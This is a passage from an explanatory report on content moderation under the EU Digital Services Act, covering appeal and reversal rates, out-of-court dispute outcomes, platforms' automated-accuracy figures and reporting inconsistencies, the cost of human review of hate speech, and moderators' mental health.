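A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to an independent body certified under Article 21. The body's decision isn't binding, but the platform must engage with the process in good faith.

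Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish reports on their moderation, including the accuracy and error rate of their automated tools. Most services report at least once a year and the largest at least every six months, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Under Article 42, the largest platforms must also break down these accuracy figures by official EU language. The first reports in a common format appeared in February 2026 and the second in August. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) states that the format uses the same categories as the database, so outsiders can check one against the other.

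### Reasons for a removal

A statement of reasons helps a user only if it is specific. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted for March to October 2024. Towards the end of that period, the average platform gave "scope of platform service", a category that covers anything from age limits to nudity, as the reason in 41% of its statements, compared with 43% when the database opened a year earlier. The notices users receive may be more detailed than the database entries, so fewer users may have received a vague explanation than these figures suggest.

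Tessa and colleagues also cite research in which users accepted moderation decisions more readily when platforms explained them clearly. But acceptance is a poor measure of whether explanations help users whose posts broke no rule, since a convincing explanation could discourage them from making a justified appeal.

Explanations may also change how people write. If the German user learns that the slur triggered the removal, they may replace some of its letters with asterisks next time. The platform would then record fewer false positives, even though its classifier had not improved and the user was only avoiding a word that the rules allow. Researchers who counted only later removals would mistake this for progress, so they would also need to count how many wrongly treated users appealed and won.

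### How often complaints succeed

In the Digital Services Act's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them (almost 50 million), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These figures cover decisions about all kinds of posts and accounts, not only hate speech.

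The rate varies widely between platforms. The next table gives figures for the second half of 2025 from *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, 2026), a Danish government study of the first reports in the common format.

| Platform | Complaints that led to a full or partial reversal | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 69% | 7 hours |
| TikTok | 46% | 1.9 hours |
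| Instagram | 40% | 12 minutes |
| Facebook | 30% | 1.1 hours |
| Pinterest | 28% | 7.3 hours |
| YouTube | 27% | 4 hours |
| Snapchat | 12% | 11 hours |
| X | 6% | 104 hours |

X's rate is so low because three in four complaints never reached a decision. About a quarter of the rest succeeded. At Instagram, half of all complaints took 12 minutes or less, including any time in a queue. Such short times raise the question of how much of the work people did, but the platforms' reports don't show whether people or software handled the complaints.

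The rates also depend on which complaints an analyst includes. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post about the same half-year, puts YouTube's reversal rate at 9.6% instead of 27%. It counts about 7 million complaints to YouTube, compared with about 400,000 in the Danish study, probably because it includes complaints about advertisements, which YouTube reports separately.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

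As with YouTube's appeals in 2020, the few users who appeal aren't typical, so a 30% success rate doesn't mean that 30% of removals were wrong.

The table shows three made-up platforms that each remove 1,000 posts. Platforms A and B decide every appeal correctly. Platform C repeats half of its original mistakes.

| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 300 | 300 |
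| Appeals against wrongful removals | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Successful appeals | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Reversal rate | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| Wrongful removals never corrected | 70 | 270 | 285 |

A platform's reversal rate can fall without its decisions becoming more accurate. Platform B makes three times as many mistakes as Platform A but has half the reversal rate, because a smaller share of its wronged users appeal and more people appeal without a good case. Platform C has the lowest reversal rate only because it handles appeals badly.

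A platform can also affect who appeals. The Act lets platforms temporarily stop handling complaints from people who often make plainly unfounded ones. YouTube reported doing this about 1.5 million times in the second half of 2025, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Many of those cases may have involved advertisers, but the rule might still make users who have already lost several appeals hesitate to file another.

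### Hate-speech complaints on Facebook

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives separate figures for each rule. The table covers posts and comments that Facebook removed in the EU between January and June 2025. Some complaints concern earlier removals, so the columns don't match exactly.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Complaints | Restored after a complaint | Complaints that succeeded |
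|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 312,166 | 54,020 | 17% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% |
| All reasons | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% |

There was about one complaint for every five hate-speech removals, compared with fewer than one for every ten removals overall. But complaints about hate-speech removals succeeded only a third as often as complaints overall.

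The figures fit two explanations. One is that Facebook made fewer mistakes about hate speech. Software carried out about half of the hate-speech removals and 94% of the nudity removals, so reviewers may already have cleared many of the harmless posts that classifiers had flagged as hateful. The other is that appeals catch fewer of the mistakes about hate speech, which are harder to spot on a second look than mistakes about nudity. Someone who rereads a post that quotes a slur may misunderstand it just as the first reviewer did, in which case the 12% partly reflects mistakes that appeals missed.

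Facebook also reduced the distribution of 48,115 posts as possible hateful conduct, and software nearly always made the decision. Users complained about 9,516 of these decisions and won 46% of the time. This suggests that software makes more mistakes when it acts alone, but the two success rates aren't directly comparable because Facebook can reduce the distribution of a post that doesn't break its rules.

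People who complained that Facebook had wrongly left something up succeeded less often. Facebook removed the content in about 10% of these 1.9 million cases, which involved posts and comments of all kinds.

### Appeals Centre Europe

An outside body can help show whether platforms repeat their mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies certified under Article 21, reports on a year of disputes in its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*. The Centre checks whether a platform followed its own rules, including their exceptions, and doesn't apply a separate definition of hate speech.

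The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes and made about 10,300 decisions. In 7,378 of these, it ruled for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the disputed content. A default ruling doesn't show whether the post broke a rule, so the table includes only cases in which the Centre examined the content.

| Dispute | Platform overturned | Platform upheld | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
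| All disputes | 1,714 | 1,193 | 59% |
| Reported hate speech left up | 1,006 | 427 | 70% |
| Posts removed as hate speech | 35 | 42 | 45% |

If default rulings counted as ordinary wins for users, the platforms would have lost 88% of all disputes instead of 59%. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that the largest platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that out-of-court bodies decided in the second half of 2025, but default rulings may inflate this figure too. For the first half of the year, the European Commission reported that these bodies had overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The difference could come from a growing number of default rulings, so it is weak evidence that platforms' decisions got worse.

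The 70% for hate speech left online ranged from 58% at YouTube to 83% at TikTok. Many disputes came from organisations that monitor hate speech and presumably pick posts they think clearly break the rules. Three such groups, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the disputes in which the Centre reviewed content left online. The 70% therefore doesn't mean that platforms wrongly leave up 70% of the posts users report. Still, the Centre identified 1,006 posts that broke a platform's own hate-speech rules and stayed online after someone reported them.

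The figure for removals is less reliable. With only 77 cases, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and these cases were not random because users chose to bring them. Platforms also supplied the content in only about a third of all removal disputes, and may have done so more often when they expected to win or when the post was easy to find.

The Centre overturned hate-speech removals much more often than Facebook reversed its own. This may be partly because people who take a dispute to the Centre have stronger cases than most, and because the Centre's figure covers several platforms. The gap could also arise if a platform's staff tended to repeat the original mistake.

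The Centre examined almost 19 times as many decisions to leave hate speech up as decisions to remove it. Part of the reason is that anyone can send a link to a post that is still online, and the Centre can use the link if the platform doesn't respond within 30 days. Once a platform has removed a post, the Centre depends on the platform for a copy. Out-of-court review therefore works better for people who want hate removed than for people whose harmless posts a platform has labelled as hate.

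Users who lose an entire account are in the worst position. More than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts fell within the Centre's remit, but platforms gave it enough material to decide fewer than 150 on their merits. Meta provided the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Sometimes platforms replied that they couldn't find the post that led to the suspension, or sent only the text of the user's profile.

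A dispute can reverse a wrong decision when the platform cooperates. In March 2025, a Romanian user challenged a TikTok suspension for hate speech. TikTok supplied the post in May, and the Centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok then restored the post and cancelled the strike, as the Centre recommended.

However, platforms often ignore or reject the Centre's decisions. It issued more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three monitoring groups and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, another organisation submitted hundreds of disputes about racist content on Instagram. The Centre overturned Meta's decision in all 20 cases it had reviewed so far, but several of the posts stayed online. The Centre took 65 days on average, so even a decision that a platform accepts can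 come late.

### What platforms publish about automated errors

Published error rates need not depend on who appeals, because a platform can check a random sample of its decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the accuracy figures from the first reports in the common format. The table shows six platforms' figures for their automated moderation of all kinds of violations, not just hate speech, in the second half of 2025.

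| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's accuracy can round to 100% even though its software misses nearly half of all violations, because most posts break no rule. If 100 posts in a million break a rule, software with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 52, miss 48 and wrongly flag about two others. That is 50 mistakes in a million decisions, or an accuracy of 99.995%.

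Precision is more useful than recall to an innocent user. At YouTube's precision, about one flag in seven would be wrong. YouTube's recall would mean that its software finds only 15 of every 10,000 violations, which is so low that YouTube may have calculated recall differently from the others.

The Act requires these figures for each language, but only Facebook and Instagram provided them for all 24. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest did not break them down by language or country.

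For the first half of 2025, Meta had published another measure, the share of automated actions that it later reversed. The overall rate for Facebook and Instagram was 4.1%. For posts on Facebook, the lowest rate in any language was 5.9%, in Slovenian, and the rate was 10.7% in English, 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese. Since the overall rate is lower than the rate for every language, it must include many decisions that the language figures leave out, perhaps on Instagram or about content without text. Someone who posts on Facebook in Italian and relied on the overall rate would greatly underestimate how often Meta reverses automated actions on such posts.

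Meta acknowledges that some restored posts had not been removed in error, and that some posts removed in error are never restored. A low rate in Slovenian might therefore mean that the software works well, or that few Slovenian users appeal successfully.

### Contradictions in the public record

The statements of reasons should let researchers check the platforms' own reports, but the two often don't match. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported about 30 million actions it took on its own initiative against users' content under its rules. Trujillo and colleagues found only 170,000 in the database. TikTok reported 259 million and submitted 169 million. Facebook's two totals differed by about 7%.

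X has given contradictory accounts of its use of software since the database opened. It acknowledges using automated tools in its reports, but it marked 99% of its recent statements in Tessa and colleagues' data as purely manual. According to those statements, X also acted on posts with no delay. Most of the statements concerned synthetic media such as deepfakes, which people could hardly find by hand that quickly. The discrepancy persisted in late 2025, when X reported taking almost 21 million actions on its own initiative but submitted no statements for them. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the reports and the database entries.

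Facebook and Instagram are similarly inconsistent. Their reports describe extensive automation, but they marked none of their statements as fully automated. Reliable labels would at least let researchers see how much hate speech is removed without human review. The database currently can't show how common human review is, let alone whether it prevents errors.

In the reports for late 2025, the eight platforms put about 240 million decisions into categories labelled "other", according to Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. Better labels would solve only part of the problem, because a statement doesn't identify the post, so nobody outside the platform can judge whether the removal was right. Platforms also don't have to report the post's language, as Papaevangelou and Votta point out.

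Under the Act, approved researchers can also request internal data from the largest platforms. If they could have independent experts judge 1,000 randomly chosen hate-speech removals, they could measure an error rate of 10% to within about two percentage points. They would learn more about wrongful removals from this sample than from millions of appeals.

### Repairing errors and preventing them

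Appeals correct errors. Even if some of the 50 million reversals were mistakes, users recovered many posts and accounts, including more than 22,000 posts that Facebook had removed for hateful conduct in six months.

It is harder to show that platforms then make fewer mistakes. Appeals can reduce them if engineers learn from the results. Meta monitors how often users appeal each automated tool's decisions and how often they win. If the numbers look abnormal, engineers may have people check a sample of the tool's decisions, or stop using the tool. For software that removes copies of banned images, staff recheck the original image. Meta doesn't publish error rates from before and after such corrections.

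The Oversight Board's cases give mixed evidence on whether appeals reduce errors. Meta changed its software after the breast cancer post, but it kept removing the Colombian cartoon even though nearly every appeal succeeded.

The effect of publishing error rates is also uncertain. Instagram's precision rose after Meta began to publish it, but the company was changing its moderation systems at the same time. Outsiders can't apply the same pressure over hate speech, because Meta doesn't publish most of its test results or its precision on hate speech.

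Monitoring appeals for unusual numbers is also better at catching sudden failures than long-standing ones. If a faulty update doubles the number of successful appeals overnight, engineers will probably notice. A classifier that has always mislabelled reclaimed slurs as attacks will produce about the same number of appeals every month, or fewer if the affected users have given up appealing.

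## What human review costs and who pays

Human review costs platforms money, and it also burdens the people who do it and the users whose posts wait for a decision. The most detailed public estimate of the financial cost comes from a 2026 audit by Tonneau and colleagues, who measured how much hate speech Twitter removed and calculated what it would cost to remove more.

### How much hate Twitter removed

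The audit covers 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, in eight languages and from four mainly English-speaking countries. For each language and country, the researchers took 30,000 tweets at random. They drew another 15,000 in a way that favoured tweets with many likes, replies and retweets in their first ten minutes, to measure how much of the hate people saw. Thirty-six annotators supplied 1.6 million labels, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish.

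Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets had disappeared. The table covers the random samples in the eight languages. Annotators looked for scams and adult content in only a third of those tweets.

| Kind of tweet | Number found | Gone after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 706 | 20% |
| Adult content | 1,269 | 50% |
| Scam | 147 | 56% |

Twitter may have removed fewer than 20% of the hateful tweets. It had suspended the accounts that posted 8.6% of them. Another 11.8% had disappeared individually, and it is unclear from the data whether Twitter or the user deleted them. Hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear if they called for violence or spread quickly. Compared with neutral tweets from similar accounts, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to be gone and adult content 17 points, while the difference for hate was too small to distinguish from chance.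 Elon Musk bought Twitter about a month after users posted these tweets, but the researchers attribute most of the result to the earlier management because platforms usually act within weeks, if they act at all.

GPT-5.1 flagged too many harmless tweets to be used without human review, even though its prompt defined hate speech and told it to pass posts that were merely offensive or political. Classifiers were better at ranking tweets, so the researchers calculated the cost of having people read the highest-scoring ones.

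### Sixty cents a decision

In their simulation, three reviewers judge each tweet separately. Each reviewer judges 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and those 800 judgements are enough to settle about 267 tweets. At the English-language wage of $20 an hour, each judgement costs 20 cents and each decision 60 cents. For other languages, the researchers adjusted the wage for local purchasing power, so a decision costs about 45 cents in German and 14 cents in Arabic.

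The table applies these prices to the earlier example of a million posts, in which a classifier flags 9,971 harmless posts and 2,610 hateful ones. It assumes that each reviewer misjudges 10% of each kind and that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. In the middle column, a second reviewer checks only the posts the first would remove, and the platform removes a post only if both agree.

| | One reviewer | Second reviewer checks removals | Majority of three |
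|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2,516 | $3,185 | $7,549 |
| Harmless posts removed | 997 | 100 | 279 |
| Hateful posts cleared | 261 | 496 | 73 |

The first reviewer saves almost 9,000 harmless posts from removal, at about 28 cents each. A second reviewer who checks removals saves about 900 more at about 75 cents each, but also leaves up another 235 hateful posts. A majority vote of three reviewers reduces both kinds of mistake, but costs about $5.55 for each further mistake it prevents. If mistakes are concentrated in confusing posts, as in the earlier example where a tenth of posts misled 55% of reviewers, about 320 wrongful removals would remain with a second check and 640 with a majority vote.

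GPT-6 Sol could check the same posts for about $15, which helps explain why Meta reportedly expects AI moderation to save it billions of dollars a year.

### What a platform could get for the money

The simulation ranks each tweet by its hate score multiplied by log(1 + *e*), where *e* is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. Reviewers therefore start with tweets that look hateful and are spreading. The logarithm stops a few viral tweets from dominating the ranking.

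Ranking tweets by early engagement makes review much cheaper because a small share of hateful tweets gets most of the attention. Two thirds of them had no engagement in the first ten minutes, while the top 11% accounted for 80% of engagement. But a tweet with no early engagement scores zero, because log(1) is zero, and goes to the bottom of the queue however hateful it is, so a threat that only its target reads could stay online.

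With the staff Twitter reported, human review would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate in the six languages with staffing figures. The next table gives the annual cost of preventing more of this exposure. Percentages are of Twitter's 2021 worldwide revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Goal | Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | English | German | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
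| Prevent 80% of exposure | 3 | 100 | 1.3% | $21 million | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 200 | 0.2% | $3 million | 1.3% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 100 | 8.2% | $14 million | 16.6% |

For English tweets, 1.3% of revenue is about $66 million a year. At 60 cents per decision, that pays for roughly 300,000 decisions a day, or about 0.6% of English tweets. The faster rate in the second row is plausible, since the Snapchat moderators described earlier took about 18 seconds per post, or 200 posts an hour.

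Tonneau and colleagues compare these costs with the largest fines that regulators can impose. The UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's global turnover, and the EU's Digital Services Act up to 6%. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which the EU law has largely replaced, allowed up to €50 million, or about $52.5 million at the time. The costs for English and German are well below these limits. The 7.9% for all eight languages is above the EU limit and below the UK one, though the difference from the UK limit is within the margin of error. But no single law covers all of that content. The researchers conclude that hate stays online because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits.

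The comparison shows that a platform could afford the review, but it doesn't show that the risk of fines would be enough to make it pay. A company that cared only about money would spend $66 million a year to avoid a $508 million fine only if the spending made that fine at least 13 percentage points less likely each year. For German, the reduction would have to be about 40 points. Regulators have rarely imposed fines close to the maximum. Germany fined Facebook €2 million for incomplete reporting, and the EU's first fine under the Digital Services Act was €120 million, imposed on X in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules.

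Fines for leaving illegal hate speech online also do little to help people whose harmless posts a classifier flags. A company could avoid such fines more cheaply by skipping human review and letting software remove every doubtful post, although the EU's rules on appeals make that somewhat harder.

### Assumptions behind the estimate

The simulation assumes that reviewers act soon after a tweet appears. It also uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure how much exposure review prevents. A platform would have those figures only after that engagement had happened. The result therefore depends on whether early engagement predicts how many people see a tweet later, which is plausible but can't be confirmed with ten minutes of data.

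The simulation also assumes that reviewers never clear a hateful tweet. With three reviewers, the error from this assumption might be small, but the annotators agreed only moderately, which suggests that many cases would be hard. The estimate does not count harmless tweets that reviewers would wrongly remove, so it covers the cost of reducing hate but not the cost of sparing innocent users.

The data cover only text from one day. Images and videos may take longer to review, and the amount of hate could be quite different during an election or after a terrorist attack. The staffing figures come from October 2023, after Twitter had cut its workforce, so its 2022 staff could probably have prevented more than 24.5% of exposure. The researchers also assumed that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate speech, based on a report for 2024.

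The estimate understates some costs and overstates others. It leaves out managers, training and offices, and assumes reviewers read likely hate for eight hours a day. If a platform limited this to four hours and gave reviewers no other work, the cost of a decision would double to $1.20. But platforms probably use fewer than three reviewers for most posts, and can hire English speakers in countries with lower wages than the United States. A newer model that ranked tweets better would also reduce the number people had to read.

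### Languages with the fewest reviewers

With the staff Twitter reported, reviewers would have seen about 25% of hateful tweets in German but only about 1% of those in Spanish. They would have prevented a meaningful share of exposure to hateful tweets in English, French and German, and almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Twitter gave no staffing figures for Indonesian or Turkish in its filing. The study did not cover Japanese, which accounted for 21% of all tweets.

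The same number of moderators would prevent more exposure to hate speech in some languages than in others. In the simulation, about 1,000 moderators prevented most exposure in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many because it had more tweets and a less accurate classifier. Moderating English, French and German tweets would together cost about 2.1% of Twitter's revenue. Moderating the other five languages would cost about 5.8%, even though the researchers assumed lower wages for those moderators.

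Fines under British and EU law make this inequality worse. Most Arabic and Turkish content is outside the reach of those laws, so companies have the strongest reasons to pay for review in languages that already get the most. In the neglected languages, hate stays online if the platform acts only after human review, but if software decides instead, nobody who knows the language checks whether a flagged post was a quotation or a joke.

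The removal figures don't show a clear effect of staffing, however. Hateful tweets disappeared more often in English (26%) than in Portuguese (9%), but the samples were too small to establish a difference between languages. Hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in the other languages, even though a law required their removal.

### Who does the work

Platforms often hire reviewers through other companies. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reported that Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, provided most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. In Barcelona, the Canadian company Telus reviewed posts for Meta in Spanish, Catalan, French, Dutch, Hebrew and Portuguese from 2018. According to *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (The Straits Times, 2026), 2,062 people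 lost their jobs in 2025 when Meta ended the contract.

Telus paid the Barcelona moderators different wages depending on the language they worked in. A union is asking a court to cancel the moderators' layoffs, which it calls retaliation. It says more than half of those laid off had already begun legal action over pay discrimination. Meta and Telus say the reasons for the layoffs were economic. Meta's lawyer described Meta's relationship with Telus as "purely commercial".

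Courts partly determine who pays when moderation work makes someone ill. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that 185 moderators who worked for Sama in Kenya are seeking $1.6 billion after losing their jobs, and that an appeals court has allowed their case against Meta to proceed. Meta had argued that it did not employ them and that Kenyan courts had no authority over it.

In December 2024, lawyers filed medical reports with Nairobi's employment court on more than 140 Facebook moderators. The head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital had diagnosed them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions, according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024). The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* lists severe PTSD, generalised anxiety and major depression among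 the diagnoses. Thirty former moderators have also sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the dispute was still unresolved in November 2026, when a human rights group called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

The diagnoses are serious evidence that these people were harmed, but they can't show how common such illness is among moderators, because people who are ill have more reason to join a lawsuit.

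### How many reviewers become ill

Surveys give a better idea of the rate. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports a survey of moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. About 80% of its roughly 200 moderators replied, so the results are less likely to overrepresent those with problems. Most worked in Asia, and 77% said they saw hate speech at work.

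Of the 160 moderators who replied, 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress and 29% had low wellbeing. Those who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often. Using the company's wellbeing services was associated with fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but not with less distress overall. However, half of the moderators who had previously worked in customer support said moving to moderation had improved their wellbeing.

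Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators after contacting contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Almost four in five earned the equivalent of $30,000 a year or less. The researchers also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support. Trained clinicians interviewed both groups.

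| | International moderators | US moderators | US comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, from questionnaire | 26% | 26% | 15% |
| Probable depression, from questionnaire | 48% | 42% | 31% |
| Current PTSD, from interview | not measured | 5% | 0% |
| Current mood disorder, from interview | not measured | 16% | 0% |
| Past major depression, from interview | not measured | 58% | 27% |

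The questionnaires suggest that about a quarter of moderators have PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one of the 19 they met. The questionnaire rates are therefore better read as a sign of symptoms than as a count of people with the disorder. The two US groups' questionnaire results also differed too little to rule out chance. The interviewers did find more mood disorders among the moderators, but only three people had a current one. Neither survey measured people's health before they started the job, so some may already have been ill.

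Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between moderators' symptoms and how many hours a day they spent on distressing material. This may be because nearly everyone spent about four hours or less on it, perhaps under limits set by employers. Moderators who thought their employer cared less about wellbeing had more symptoms of depression. A platform could therefore reduce harm by improving working conditions as well as by limiting exposure, though depressed people may also judge their workplace more harshly.

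Most of the people in this research also reviewed pornography, terrorism or child abuse, so the results don't show how much harm comes from reading hateful text. The 60-cent estimate leaves out the cost of any illness. If an employer doesn't pay for treatment and lost work, the moderators and the public health system do.

### Hiding or softening the words

Software can blur a violent image before a reviewer sees it. *HateBuffer* tested an equivalent for text with 80 people in South Korea, 11 of whom had moderated online communities. They acted as moderators for a fictional news site and judged 100 comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the original comments. A second saw them with the target's name covered, so a comment blaming women for the country's problems no longer showed whom it blamed. A third saw milder wording written by GPT-4o. A fourth saw both changes but could click to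 reveal the original words.

The changes didn't measurably protect people's mood. On a scale from −24 to 24, the average balance of positive and negative feelings fell from 10–12 before the task to 0–3 after it, with no significant difference between the groups. Everyone also became more tired. Yet 75% of those asked about the softened wording said it helped protect them, and some said in interviews that it stopped them from absorbing the commenters' opinions. A single session of under an hour can't show whether such a benefit would build up over months.

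The next table shows how well the groups did. Half of the comments were hateful, so the share of harmless comments deleted can be calculated from the accuracy and the share of hateful comments deleted.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Hateful comments deleted | Harmless comments deleted | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 79% | 62% | 4% | 18 |
| Target covered | 75% | 54% | 4% | 18 |
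| Words softened | 80% | 67% | 7% | 26 |
| Both, with originals on request | 79% | 71% | 13% | 25 |

The researchers found no significant differences in accuracy or in the share of hateful comments deleted. Even when accuracy is similar, though, the mistakes can affect different people. Compared with people who saw the originals from the start, those who could choose to reveal them deleted more of the hateful comments but also about three times as many harmless ones. With only 20 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance, but a platform should check for it before using such a tool.

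The effect on speed is clearer. People took about 44% longer when the words were softened, which would raise the cost of a decision from 60 cents to about 87 cents.

### The cost of waiting

A hateful post can keep doing harm while it waits for review. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes the killing of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, during the war in Tigray. Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and alleged links to a rebel party, and users called him a "snake". Three weeks after the first of these posts, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. His son is among those suing Meta, alleging that its algorithms amplified hateful content during the war. The court has not yet ruled. Three weeks was long enough for a reviewer to act, though nobody can know whether faster removal would have prevented the killing.

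Delay also harms people whose posts a platform has wrongly removed. A comment on a football match or a protest may have few readers left by the time the platform restores it. Suppose a post normally reaches half of its remaining audience every six hours, and the platform removes it immediately after posting. If the platform restores it after 1.9 hours, TikTok's median time to decide a complaint, the post has lost about 20% of its audience. After LinkedIn's median of seven hours it has lost 55%, and after X's 104 hours practically all of it. The real losses would be larger, because those times are measured from the user's complaint rather than from the removal.

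Whether a platform hides flagged posts during review determines whom the delay harms. In the million-post example, leaving the posts up keeps 2,610 hateful ones visible until they are reviewed, while hiding them keeps 9,971 harmless ones out of view. Participants in the survey by Lammerts and colleagues minded missed hate more than a wrongful label, but there are nearly four times as many harmless posts as hateful ones in this example.

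A platform can treat flagged posts differently depending on how much harm they might do. If leaving a hateful post up does 10 units of harm and hiding a harmless one does 5, as in the earlier deferral example, hiding a post during review does less expected harm when it is more than one-third likely to be hateful. For a post that names someone and encourages violence, the harm of leaving it up might be 100 instead of 10. The platform should then hide the post if the probability is above about 5%, and have a person review it before other posts.
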